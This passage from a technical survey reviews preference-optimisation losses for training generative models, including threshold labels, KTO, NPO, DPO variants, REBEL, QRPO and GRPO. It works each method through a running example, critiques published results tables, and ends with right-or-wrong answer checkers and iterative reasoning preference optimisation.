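The weight w gives less influence to responses near the threshold, whose labels are the least certain. With τ = 1.5 and c = 5, the value Bai and colleagues recommend, the weights in the example range from 3.5 for A, B and H to 18.5 for D and E. The two wrong labels then carry 15% of the total weight instead of 25%. However, the weight measures distance from the global threshold, not the prompt's own baseline, so G's wrong label gets a weight of 8.5, more than twice the weight of A's correct label. The weights also depend on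 the scorer's units, so a developer who changes scorers has to choose c again.

Bai and colleagues prove that, with enough data, training converges to the policy that minimises this loss. They also state that the labels match the ideal ones up to the noise in the scores and the error in estimating the threshold. This second result cannot hold in general, because a quarter of the labels in the example are wrong even though its scores and median are exact. The proof does not allow for baselines that differ between prompts. Bai and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem in their limitations and suggest thresholds that depend on the prompt if scores vary strongly between prompts.

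### Results on images and video

Bai and colleagues tested the method only on image and video models, not on language models. In the first experiment, they generated images for 10,000 prompts, scored them with reward models and trained for 78 steps. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on the images above the threshold. Stable Diffusion v1.4's score on ImageReward, one of the reward models used for testing, rose from 0.14 to 0.23 with supervised fine-tuning and to 0.35 with the threshold method. The score of a second model, Meissonic, rose from 0.82 to 0.92 with supervised fine-tuning and to 0.94 with the threshold method, so the bad examples added only 0.02.

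The second experiment used Pick-a-Pic v2, a collection of human choices between images. The researchers scored each image by counting its wins, then split the images at the median score. This gave 237,530 good images and 690,538 bad ones. These counts don't fit the rule as stated, since at least half of any set lies at or above its median.

Stable Diffusion v1.5 trained on this data had the highest average score from all five reward models on all three sets of test prompts. GPT-5, used as a separate judge, also preferred its images to those of every competitor. But most of the improvement did not depend on the new loss. On the HPSv2 prompts, the ImageReward score was 0.14 before training, 0.37 with a version of DPO for images, 0.74 with a version of KTO and 0.76 with the threshold method. Two other methods, AlignProp and DSPO, scored exactly the same as the untrained model on two of the three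 prompt sets, which suggests that their training had no effect or that the researchers tested the wrong model.

The choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice between this loss and KTO. The table shows ImageReward scores after training with different thresholds.

| Percentile of the cut | Pick-a-Pic prompts | PartiPrompts | HPSv2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
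| 30th | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 50th | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 70th | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 90th | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Bai and colleagues attribute the drop above the median to a shortage of good examples. Their loss does not compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad labels, as KTO's weights can. With a cut at the 90th percentile, Ethayarajh and colleagues' rule would give each good response 9 to 13.5 times the weight of a bad one. That might reverse some of the drop, but nobody has shown that it does.

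The confidence weight also seems to help. On four of the five reward models, images from the model trained with c = 5 scored higher than those from the model trained with c = 1 about two-thirds of the time. The paper does not report results for c = 0, which would show the effect of having no weight.

The video experiment used Wan, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Its overall score rose from −2.09 to −1.69 with supervised fine-tuning, to −1.37 with KTO and to −1.18 with the threshold method. The reward model VideoReward produced both the training scores and the test scores, so the experiment could not detect over-optimisation.

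### Learning the threshold from a few pairs

The median is an arbitrary threshold, since nothing guarantees that half the responses are good. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, use a small number of labelled pairs to find a better threshold. Their method also trains on a large pool of unlabelled single responses, such as those collected for supervised fine-tuning.

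The score in this method comes from the policy itself and is β times SimPO's average log-probability per token. Each training step has four parts:

1. The program calculates this score for the chosen and rejected responses in the batch and estimates how each group's scores are distributed.
2. It finds the threshold δ that would misclassify the fewest responses, counting chosen ones below δ and rejected ones above it. A running average keeps δ from jumping between batches.
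3. It labels each unpaired response as good if its score exceeds δ and as bad otherwise. Labels that a model assigns in this way are called pseudo-labels.
4. It updates the policy on the pairs with SimPO's loss and on the single responses with −log σ(score − δ) for good ones and −log σ(δ − score) for bad ones.

The pairs have nearly all the weight at first, and that weight gradually shifts to the single responses. The push on a single response is strongest when its score is close to δ, where the label is least reliable. This is the opposite of Bai and colleagues' weighting.

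The paper's theorem gives conditions under which a perfect threshold exists. Suppose the scores of chosen and rejected responses have means μ_w and μ_l, with μ_w the higher, and tails that fall off at least as fast as a normal distribution's, with spreads σ_w and σ_l. For n pairs, some threshold lies above every rejected score and below every chosen one with probability at least 1 − α if there are distances t₁ and t₂ that together fit between the means and satisfy

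n × [ exp(−t₁² / 2σ_l²) + exp(−t₂² / 2σ_w²) ] ≤ α

With 611 pairs, both spreads equal to 1 and α = 0.05, the two means must be about nine standard deviations apart. Real scorers produce a much smaller gap. If a scorer orders 70% of pairs correctly and its scores are independent and normally distributed, the means are only 0.74 standard deviations apart, and the best threshold mislabels about 36% of single responses. In this simple case, threshold labels are wrong more often than pair labels, which are wrong 30% of the time, even without differences between prompts. Lee and colleagues present the theorem as a conceptual foundation, and their method needs only the best available threshold, even if it mislabels some responses.

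They trained on 611 or 6,113 pairs from UltraFeedback (1% or 10% of the collection) and 20,786 single responses from UltraChat, a set of generated conversations. The pairs stand in for human labels, though GPT-4 supplied the ratings behind them. With 611 pairs, their method gave Mistral-7B-Instruct a length-corrected win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.0% for DPO and 16.4% for KTO on the same pairs. With 6,113 pairs, the win rate was 30.0%, compared with 19.1% for the best competing method. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained less. With 611 pairs, their method did no better on it than the best competing method, and with 6,113 pairs the win rates were 20.7% and 16.7%.

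These competitors did not use the UltraChat responses, so Lee and colleagues added a control that did. They trained Mistral on the pairs with DPO or SimPO, and on every UltraChat response with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, as if all of the responses were good.

| Training | 611 pairs | 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| SimPO with supervised fine-tuning | 25.1% | 27.3% |
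| DPO with supervised fine-tuning | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| Learned threshold | 26.7% | 30.0% |

Most of the gain therefore came from the extra text, not from sorting it into good and bad. The threshold method beats DPO with supervised fine-tuning by 0.2 and 0.5 points, well within the margin of error. It beats the SimPO version by 1.6 and 2.7 points. This comparison is fairer because the method uses SimPO's loss on pairs. The table gives little support for Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the sorting is critical.

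Because the policy scores its own training data, it may reinforce preferences it already has. In a toy task, the researchers trained GPT-2 to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest. They then reversed half the labels on ten pairs, so those pairs contained no information about which word to prefer. The method still scored 75.7%, compared with 57% to 59% for the other methods. The correct preference may have come partly from the probabilities GPT-2 already gave to short words. A model with the opposite tendency could have become more confident in the wrong answer.

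### Discarding the middle

In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested KTO using only the top- and bottom-scoring responses. They sampled four responses from Mistral-7B-Instruct to each of 13,559 prompts. Three separate copies of Qwen3-8B rated each response's helpfulness, factuality and conciseness from 1 to 10. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could deduct up to 0.15 points from each rating.

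A response counted as good if all three ratings were at least 7, and as bad if all three were at most 4. The variance of the three ratings also had to be below 2.5. Of the 54,236 responses, 1,871 (3.45%) met these criteria, split almost equally between good and bad.

| Data for KTO | Examples | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 7.41 | 52.7 |
| Standard preference data | 20,000 | 7.25 | 54.0 |
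| Random subset of the sampled responses | 1,871 | 7.10 | 52.8 |
| Cut at 7 and 4, without the variance condition | 4,297 | 7.24 | 53.6 |
| Cut at 7 and 4, with the variance condition | 1,871 | 7.50 | 57.3 |

Training on the fully filtered data worked better than training on the standard data, with less than a tenth as many examples. But using only the cutoffs of 7 and 4 left the model below its starting score on MT-Bench, so the result depends on the variance condition. Three ratings between 7 and 10 can't have a variance above 2 (or 3, by the other common formula), so a limit of 2.5 should remove no responses, or only those whose ratings span the full range. Puzzlingly, it removed more than half. Until someone explains this, the experiment is weak evidence for discarding responses with middling scores.

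GPT-4o also compared the filtered model's responses with those of a model trained by SimPO. It preferred the filtered model's responses 50% of the time and the SimPO model's 27%, and the rest were ties. The SimPO model differed in both loss and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cut. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the filter kept a similar share of responses but did not improve the MT-Bench score.

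Mistral's score on the mathematics part of MT-Bench fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suspect that the conciseness rating penalised long derivations, and that the strict cut removed many of the mathematics prompts, which were already few. The second effect is likely with fixed thresholds, which drop a prompt entirely when all its responses get middling scores.

### Training on low scores alone

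In the extreme case, a developer keeps only the low-scored responses and trains against them with NPO. The developer then doesn't have to decide which responses are good enough to encourage, but does have to assume that the model should stop writing responses that score low within their group.

The worst response in a group may still be good. In the example, H is the worst answer to the second prompt, yet it has the same score as B, the second-best answer to the first. A developer who trains against the lowest-scored sample may even be penalizing a response that the ideal policy would make more likely. On the first prompt, this is the case when every sample is A or B, which happens 16% of the time with two samples and 3% of the time with four.

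The NPO loss also keeps falling until C's probability reaches zero, whereas the ideal policy only halves it. A probability of zero is right for a private address, which the model should never repeat, but not for a mediocre answer.

If the remaining responses share the removed probability in proportion to their original probabilities, removing D alone raises the RLHF objective on the first prompt from 0.10 to 0.40, although the probability of C also rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The ideal policy reaches 0.68. Removing C as well lowers the objective to 0.33, because the gain in reward is smaller than the added penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training against more low-scored responses can therefore make the result worse even when every label is correct.

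A retain term would have to serve two purposes. The first is to protect the model's general ability, as in unlearning, and ordinary text or a KL penalty can do this. Abdolmaleki and colleagues calculate their KL term from both models' full distributions over the next token, so it also protects tokens that no sampled response contains. They warn that learning from bad examples needs a good estimate of this term.

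The retain set also has to show the model what to write instead. A low-scored answer usually shares much of its wording and many of its facts with better answers to the same prompt, so lowering its probability can lower theirs too. The most useful retain set would therefore contain high-scored responses to the same prompts. But a developer who has those also has preference pairs and could use DPO.

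No published experiment appears to have sampled groups of responses, kept only the low-scored ones and trained on them with NPO. Abdolmaleki and colleagues came close by training on the two lowest-scored of four samples, but they used their own loss. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest test of NPO itself, but it used rejected responses from existing preference datasets.

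They first applied NPO to all the bad responses in their training data from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. A reward model's average score for Llama-2-7B-Chat barely improved, from −20.36 to −20.04, while the score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved more, from −19.83 to −17.99. They also made Llama 2 unlearn random groups of 32 bad responses, and some groups made the model's alignment worse.

Their explanation is that unlearning a response helps only if the parameter change that makes it less likely also raises the average reward. They estimate this by comparing two gradients, then select and weight the most useful responses. With this selection, NPO raised Llama 3's score to −13.82, though the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 7.6 to 20.2. Llama 2's score still rose only to −19.64. The selection also brings back information about good behaviour, because it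 requires estimating how each change affects the reward.

On UltraFeedback, they compared the selected bad responses with DPO on full pairs. The table shows length-corrected win rates.

| Model | Before training | NPO on selected bad responses | Gradient ascent on selected bad responses | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 11.9% | 14.4% | 20.1% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.6% | 20.6% | 24.8% | 25.3% |
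| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 10.6% | 15.0% | 14.5% |

NPO achieved between 40% and 70% of DPO's gain. Gradient ascent did better than NPO on all three models, although NPO usually does better in unlearning. Selecting and weighting the examples may have already prevented the collapse that NPO's fading weight is meant to delay, so that NPO's weaker steps were only a disadvantage. When Feng and colleagues added good responses to the training, results improved as the share of good responses grew, and their method did better than DPO when it had as many good responses as DPO.

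## Training on every score in a group of responses

Best-and-worst pairs and threshold labels both discard much of the information in the scores. For a group of A, B, C and D from the running example, with scores 2, 1, 0 and −2, best-and-worst pairing ignores B and C as well as the size of A's lead over D. Other losses use all four responses, and some also use the sizes of the scores. Each must deal with the unknown baseline β log Z(x) in its own way.

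### The whole ranking

Four scored responses form six pairs, and a developer can apply the DPO loss to all of them. A single loss can also cover the whole ranking. Rafailov and colleagues derived one from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. In this model, a judge picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on, and the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. With the rewards in the example,

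P(A, then B, then C, then D) = e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰ + e⁻²) × e¹/(e¹ + e⁰ + e⁻²) × e⁰/(e⁰ + e⁻²)

= 0.66 × 0.71 × 0.88 = 0.41

To train a policy, DPO's implicit reward r̂ takes the place of the reward. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the loss is

loss = −Σ_k log( exp(r̂_k) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r̂_j) )

The baseline cancels because it multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor. For two responses, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. It also shares DPO's problem that, when the scorer is perfectly consistent, the loss keeps falling as the implicit rewards move further apart.

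Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, compared this loss with several others on the same scored data. They sampled eight responses per prompt from T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, and had a reward model compare every pair. Each response's score was its average probability of winning. Their own loss applies DPO to all pairs, with the weight

|G_i − G_j| × | 1/log(1 + τ_i) − 1/log(1 + τ_j) |, where G = 2^score − 1

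Here τ is a response's rank in the group by the policy's implicit reward. In the running example, the average winning probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.77, 0.61, 0.44 and 0.17. If the policy already ranks the four correctly, the pair A and D has five times the weight of the pair A and B. The pair C and D has a quarter of the weight of A and B, although its scores are further apart, because the formula gives more weight to differences in rank near the top.

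The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's response to the one in the dataset.

| Loss | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each score | 39.9% | 22.0% |
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| Weighted pairs | 68.3% | 47.9% |

Fitting the whole ranking at once, with the Plackett-Luce loss, was no better than fitting all the pairs. Weighting the pairs helped a little, and people saw a larger difference than the AI judge did. When asked to choose the best of three summaries, people picked the one from the model trained with the weighted loss 40% of the time, the one from DPO 19% and the one from Plackett-Luce 16%.

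Studies disagree on whether extra responses help. Liu and colleagues found that most losses performed better with more than two responses per prompt. But the developers of Tülu 3 gained almost nothing from using every pair, and *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) also found that the number of responses made little difference.

### Offsets and weights

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put the score gap inside the DPO loss:

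loss = −log σ( margin − α f(score gap) )

The function f is usually the logarithm. With α = 1, a pair's weight at the start of training is then gap/(1 + gap), instead of DPO's 0.5. This weight is 0.8 for A and D, 0.5 for A and B, and 0.09 for a pair whose scores differ by 0.1. Pairs with a wide gap therefore keep affecting training for longer, while near-ties have little effect from the start. The loss still falls as the margin grows, so the offset doesn't give the margin a finite target.

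Adding an offset to DPO helped most when data was scarce. With 8,000 or 9,000 preference pairs, DPO barely reduced the toxicity of a 2.7-billion-parameter model's text, while DPO with an offset almost halved it. With 10,000 pairs, the two were closer. For summaries, the offset came from human ratings, and GPT-4 compared the two methods' outputs at five sampling temperatures. It preferred the offset version 48% to 62% of the time, but with 100 prompts at each temperature, only one of the five results is clearly better than chance.

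The choice of f also mattered. In the sentiment experiment, the policy reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 when f was the logarithm, but only at about 1 when f was the raw gap.

A newer method uses the gap as a weight. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, trained networks to solve routing and packing problems, such as choosing which places to visit on a limited travel budget. These networks build a solution step by step, much as a language model builds a response, and every solution has an exact score. With m for the scaled difference between two solutions' log-probabilities, the loss for a pair is

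−w log σ(m) − log σ(−m), where w = 1 + λ × (score gap) / (average gap in the batch)

The second term deliberately pushes m in the wrong direction. Without it, the loss would keep falling as m grew, so the weight would change the size of the training steps but not the value of m they lead toward. Adding the term puts the lowest loss at m = log w. In the running example, the average of the six gaps is 2.17, so with λ = 1 the target for m is 1.05 for A and D and 0.38 for A and B.

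The weighting made almost no difference on problems of the size used in training. For routes among 100 places, the average prize was 33.29 with the weighted loss and 33.26 with the unweighted one. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same networks problems with 500 places, the weighted version collected 74.9 and the unweighted one 35.7, though the weighting gave no gain on another type of routing problem of that size. The unweighted loss also lacked the reversed term, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gaps. Zhang and colleagues name the need for exact scores as a limitation, and it would be a serious one for language models, whose scorers are rarely exact.

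### Regression on the scores

A method called REBEL trains the policy until the difference between two responses' implicit rewards matches the difference between their scores. As Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, describe it, the loss for a pair is

loss = [ (r̂₁ − r̂₂) − (s₁ − s₂) ]²

where s is the score. The target is now finite and different for every pair, at 4 for A and D and 1 for A and B. If the scores are true rewards, these are exactly the margins of the ideal policy.

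Regression on single responses has to include the baseline. Liu and colleagues left it out of the squared-error loss in the table above, which trained each response's implicit reward to match its score. Because the scores lay between 0 and 1 and β was 0.05, matching them meant making even a bad response such as D about 30 times more likely. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against regression in general.

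Direct reward optimisation, which Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, introduced, trains a second network V(x) to estimate the baseline:

loss = ½ [ s − V(x) − r̂ ]²

If V(x) reaches the correct value of 0.68, the targets for A, B, C and D are 1.32, 0.32, −0.68 and −2.68, which are the ideal policy's log-ratios. Like KTO, the method needs only one scored response per prompt, but it doesn't reduce the score to a label. Richemond and colleagues report better results than KTO's on T5 models. However, errors in V(x) shift the policy's targets while both networks are still learning.

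Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, replace the second network with a sum over the responses in the dataset:

Ẑ(x) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) exp(s_j/β)

This equals Z(x) in the running example, where the four responses are the only ones possible. A real prompt has vastly more possible responses, and the few in the dataset account for almost none of the reference model's probability. Suppose each of the four has a log-probability of −100 under the reference model. The estimated baseline is then −97.6, and the target log-ratios run from 99.6 for A down to 95.6 for D. To meet these targets, the policy would have to make all four responses enormously more likely, leaving no probability for any other response.

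With a single response per prompt, the score drops out of the formula, and the loss becomes ½ (log π(y|x))², which is lowest when the policy gives that response a probability of 1. Faye and colleagues tested something close to this by keeping a quarter of UltraFeedback's responses, or about one per prompt. With GPT-4o as the judge, their method beat supervised fine-tuning on Mistral-7B in 85.1% of comparisons, and in 88.6% when they used all the responses. If their code followed the published formula, most of the advantage over supervised fine-tuning can't have come from the scores.

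The paper also reports wins over KTO and direct reward optimisation, but it does not test DPO. GPT-4o picked its method's responses over KTO's 83% to 93% of the time on prompts like those in training, and 52% to 64% of the time on four other benchmarks.

### Quantiles make the baseline computable

Matrenok and colleagues change the reward so that they don't have to estimate Z(x). With raw scores, Z(x) is the average of exp(s/β) over the reference model's responses. Estimating it is impractical at common settings because a few rare, high-scoring responses dominate the average. They calculate that if the scores follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

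Their method, quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), has four steps:

1. Sample some responses to each prompt from the reference model and score them.
2. Replace the score of each training response with its quantile q, the share of those reference samples that score no higher.
3. Calculate Z from the distribution of quantiles. If scores rarely tie, the reference model's quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the prompt, so Z is the average of exp(q/β) over that range, which is β(exp(1/β) − 1).
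4. Train the policy with the loss [ q − β log Z − r̂ ]².

With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and the baseline β log Z is 0.77. The ideal policy therefore makes a response more likely if it scores above the 77th percentile for its prompt, and less likely if it scores below. The best responses become about ten times as likely. The same rule applies to easy and hard prompts, so it also fixes the main fault of a single threshold. E, the best answer to the easier prompt in the previous section, has the same quantile as A, even though its score is 3 points higher.

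The drawback of using quantiles is that they keep only a response's rank and lose the size of the gaps between scores. If A's score were 200 instead of 2, its quantile would still be 1. The resulting policy is close to best-of-N sampling with N = 1/β + 1, which is 11 for β = 0.1.

Matrenok and colleagues ran one of the fairest comparisons of these methods. Every method used scores from the same reward model, ArmoRM, and they trained 225 models per method to find good settings. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and, in the last row, the average share of LeetCode tests that the model's programs passed.

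| Model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

QRPO did at least as well as DPO in every row, though only the 10-point lead on UltraFeedback is large. REBEL, which uses the raw gaps, was never clearly better than DPO and twice did much worse.

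QRPO's chat experiments used very few reference samples, so they don't show that detailed scores help. On Magpie-Air, a set of responses from a stronger model, they used one per prompt. The quantile is then 1 if the training response scores at least as high as that sample and 0 if not, so it works as a good or bad label with a separate threshold for each prompt. On UltraFeedback, they used three per prompt, which allows only four quantiles. The gains may come from giving each response a fixed target instead of an ever-growing margin. More reference samples did steadily improve the results when the training responses came from the reference model.

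Matrenok and colleagues also argue that converting scores to preferences adds a bias towards longer responses. In their Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, the implicit reward rose with length under DPO and SimPO but not under REBEL or QRPO. In the UltraFeedback results, however, QRPO's win rate was 65.6% before correcting for length and 49.8% after, which suggests that its responses were much longer than the competitor's.

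### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. Like PPO, it samples new responses from the policy throughout training. For each prompt it scores a group of them and gives every response an advantage:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

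The four scores in the example have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1.48, so the advantages of A, B, C and D are 1.18, 0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. Each training step changes a response's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. A clipping rule limits how much the token probabilities can change before the next round of sampling, and many versions add a KL penalty.

Adding 3 to every score doesn't change the advantages, so E, F, G and H get the same advantages as A, B, C and D. The mean of 0.25 differs from the ideal baseline of 0.68, but this matters less than a misplaced threshold does in KTO. When the responses come from the current policy, subtracting the same number from all their scores reduces the noise in the update without changing its average, whereas a misplaced threshold can change the average.

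GRPO also uses every pair, because subtracting the mean score is equivalent to comparing each response with all the others. Zhang and colleagues note that updates of this kind weight each pair by its score gap. The pair A and D therefore counts four times as much as the pair A and B.

### How close GRPO is to DPO

With two samples, the mean lies halfway between the scores and the standard deviation is half the gap. The advantages are then +1 and −1, however far apart the scores are. Before clipping, the update is

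∇ log π(y₁|x) − ∇ log π(y₂|x)

where y₁ has the higher score. This is the direction of a DPO step, and like DPO it uses only the order of the scores.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue from this likeness that GRPO is a form of DPO. They consider only answers scored as right or wrong. In that case, GRPO's update is proportional to the average gradient of the right answers minus the average gradient of the wrong ones, whatever the group size. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites the same objective as a sum over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer. On this view, a larger group only makes the estimate of the difference in gradients more precise.

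To test this, Wu and colleagues trained three small models on mathematics, with groups of 2 responses and with groups of 16. Compared with groups of 16, training with groups of 2 used an eighth as many responses, took about a fifth of the time, and reached 98.1% of the average performance. For example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 47.2% to 75.2% on the MATH-500 test with groups of 2, and to 75.9% with groups of 16.

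Small groups waste many prompts. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, two samples include both a right and a wrong answer only 18% of the time, while sixteen samples include both 81% of the time. Wu and colleagues reply that a model trained on pairs can return to the problem more often for the same number of samples. Their experiment is good evidence that GRPO doesn't need large groups, but weaker evidence about DPO, which they did not run.

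*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, when answers are scored only as right or wrong and clipping is not used, the gradients of GRPO and DPO combine the same pairwise directions and differ only in their positive weights. This difference matters because the weights determine when training stops. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the pair's margin grows, whereas GRPO's advantages don't depend on the margin. GRPO instead relies on fresh samples, so a bad response no longer appears in the training data once the policy stops producing it.

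The similarity also weakens in larger groups. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, compared 33 methods algebraically and found that ten, including DPO, share DPO's form. GRPO does not, because how it treats a pair depends on the other responses in the group. In the running example, the advantages of A and B differ by 2 if they are the only samples but by 0.68 if C and D are also present, a change that no DPO loss on A and B alone can reproduce.

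### How much depends on the size of a score

A loss that uses the size of a score is also sensitive to errors in that size. The table compares the push on each response at the start of training with β = 1, first with the original scores and then with a scorer that wrongly gives D −20 instead of −2. Only the proportions within each set of four numbers matter, because the learning rate determines the overall size.

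| Method | Push on A, B, C, D | The same if D scores −20 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst only | 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5 | unchanged |
| DPO, all pairs | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | unchanged |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.75, 0.42, −0.08, −1.08 | unchanged |
| QRPO | 0.32, 0.22, −0.08, −0.48 | unchanged |
| Direct reward optimisation, correct V(x) | 1.32, 0.32, −0.68, −2.68 | 1.33, 0.33, −0.67, −20.67 |
| REBEL, all pairs | 7, 3, −1, −9 | 25, 21, 17, −63 |
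| GRPO | 1.18, 0.51, −0.17, −1.52 | 0.69, 0.58, 0.47, −1.73 |

One wrong score makes REBEL and GRPO raise the probability of C instead of lowering it, and nearly erases the difference between A and B. Methods that use only the order of the scores are unaffected by a wrong score unless it changes the order of two responses.

Dividing by the standard deviation stops GRPO from giving more weight to prompts where the scorer uses a wider scale, but it also magnifies noise. If the four scores were 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.02, the advantages would be the same as before, even though the differences might be noise. As *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains, a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. Near-ties then have little effect, but prompts scored on a wider scale get more weight again.

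Regression on raw scores requires the most from a scorer, because a gap of 1 has to mean the same thing everywhere. ArmoRM's scores, for example, are not in Bradley-Terry units. In Matrenok and colleagues' Magpie-Air experiment, QRPO raised Llama's average score from 0.15 to 0.20. If these scores were Bradley-Terry rewards, a difference of 0.05 would mean that people prefer the better response 51% of the time, yet the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18% to 51%. A smaller β can correct for a scorer whose units are wrong by the same factor on every prompt, but not for one whose units change from prompt to prompt.

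## Responses marked by an answer checker or a majority vote

A program can often mark a response to a mathematics or programming problem as right or wrong. For mathematics, it extracts the final answer and compares it with a known one, allowing for different forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. For code, it runs the response against a set of tests. The score is 1 or 0, so nobody has to choose a threshold or decide what a gap between two scores means.

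### One group, three kinds of data

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem and the checker passes three of them. The group supplies data for all three losses:

- For DPO, any right response can be the chosen one and any wrong response the rejected one, which gives 3 × 5 = 15 possible pairs.
- For KTO, the three right responses are desirable and the five wrong ones undesirable.
- For NPO, the five wrong responses are the examples to suppress.

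These labels avoid the main fault of a single threshold on reward-model scores. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, the baseline is

β log Z(x) = β log( 1 − p + p e^(1/β) )

The baseline lies between 0 and 1 unless the model always or never solves the problem, so a right response scores above it and a wrong one below it, however hard the problem is. With p = 3/8 and β = 0.1, the baseline is 0.90, and the ideal policy makes each right response 2.7 times as likely and each wrong one about 8,000 times less likely. NPO suppresses wrong responses almost completely, which is much closer to the ideal here than it was for mediocre answers. But NPO still doesn't control which responses gain the probability that the wrong ones lose.

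### Groups that are all right or all wrong

When every response in a group gets the same mark, DPO has no pair and GRPO's advantages are all zero, so neither learns from the problem. This happens often. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the mathematics problems in each batch gave no pair. In a GRPO run in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), 234 of 600 groups (39%) gave no gradient.

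KTO and NPO need no comparison, so they could still train on groups whose responses all have the same mark, but this may do harm. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested Reinforce, a simple reinforcement learning method that gives each right response a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1, with no baseline. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.9 on three mathematics tests when it trained on every group, and 56.4 without the groups with identical marks. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the averages were 24.2 and 28.5. Groups with only wrong responses could significantly harm training. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with KTO or NPO, but both would train the model against every response in such a group, much as Reinforce does.

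When every sampled response is wrong, another option is to have the model correct one. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) sample two responses per problem. If both are wrong, they show the model one of them with the correct answer and ask for a corrected solution. They remove the final answer from this correction and keep the correction only if the model can reach the right answer from the remaining steps. The correction becomes the chosen response and the original attempt the rejected one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 22.2 on five mathematics tests with this method and 21.7 with ordinary pairs from two samples, a difference within the margin of error.

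### Iterative reasoning preference optimisation

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-2-70B-Chat, a model from 2023, on right-wrong pairs over several rounds. For GSM8K, they used about 7,500 school mathematics problems, and each round had four steps:

1. The current model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and a program marked a solution right if its final answer matched the known one.
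2. The program went through the lists of right and wrong solutions in parallel to form ten pairs per problem, starting a list again if it ran out. The list of right solutions also included a human-written one, so that problems the model never solved still gave pairs.
3. The researchers trained the model with the DPO loss plus a likelihood term on the chosen solution, divided by the solution's length.
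4. The trained model became both the starting point and the reference model for the next round.

Each round used 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and, from similar experiments, on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems).

| Round | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
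| 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

The gains shrink from round to round, partly because the model makes fewer mistakes to learn from. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000, because more questions had no wrong responses. In later rounds, the researchers sampled at a higher temperature to get more wrong responses.

Without the likelihood term, the first round reached only 61.8 on GSM8K, and the chosen solutions became less likely during training. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone reached 65.2. It made the wrong solutions almost as likely as the right ones, by raising the likelihood of both, which may be why it did worse than training on pairs with the likelihood term.

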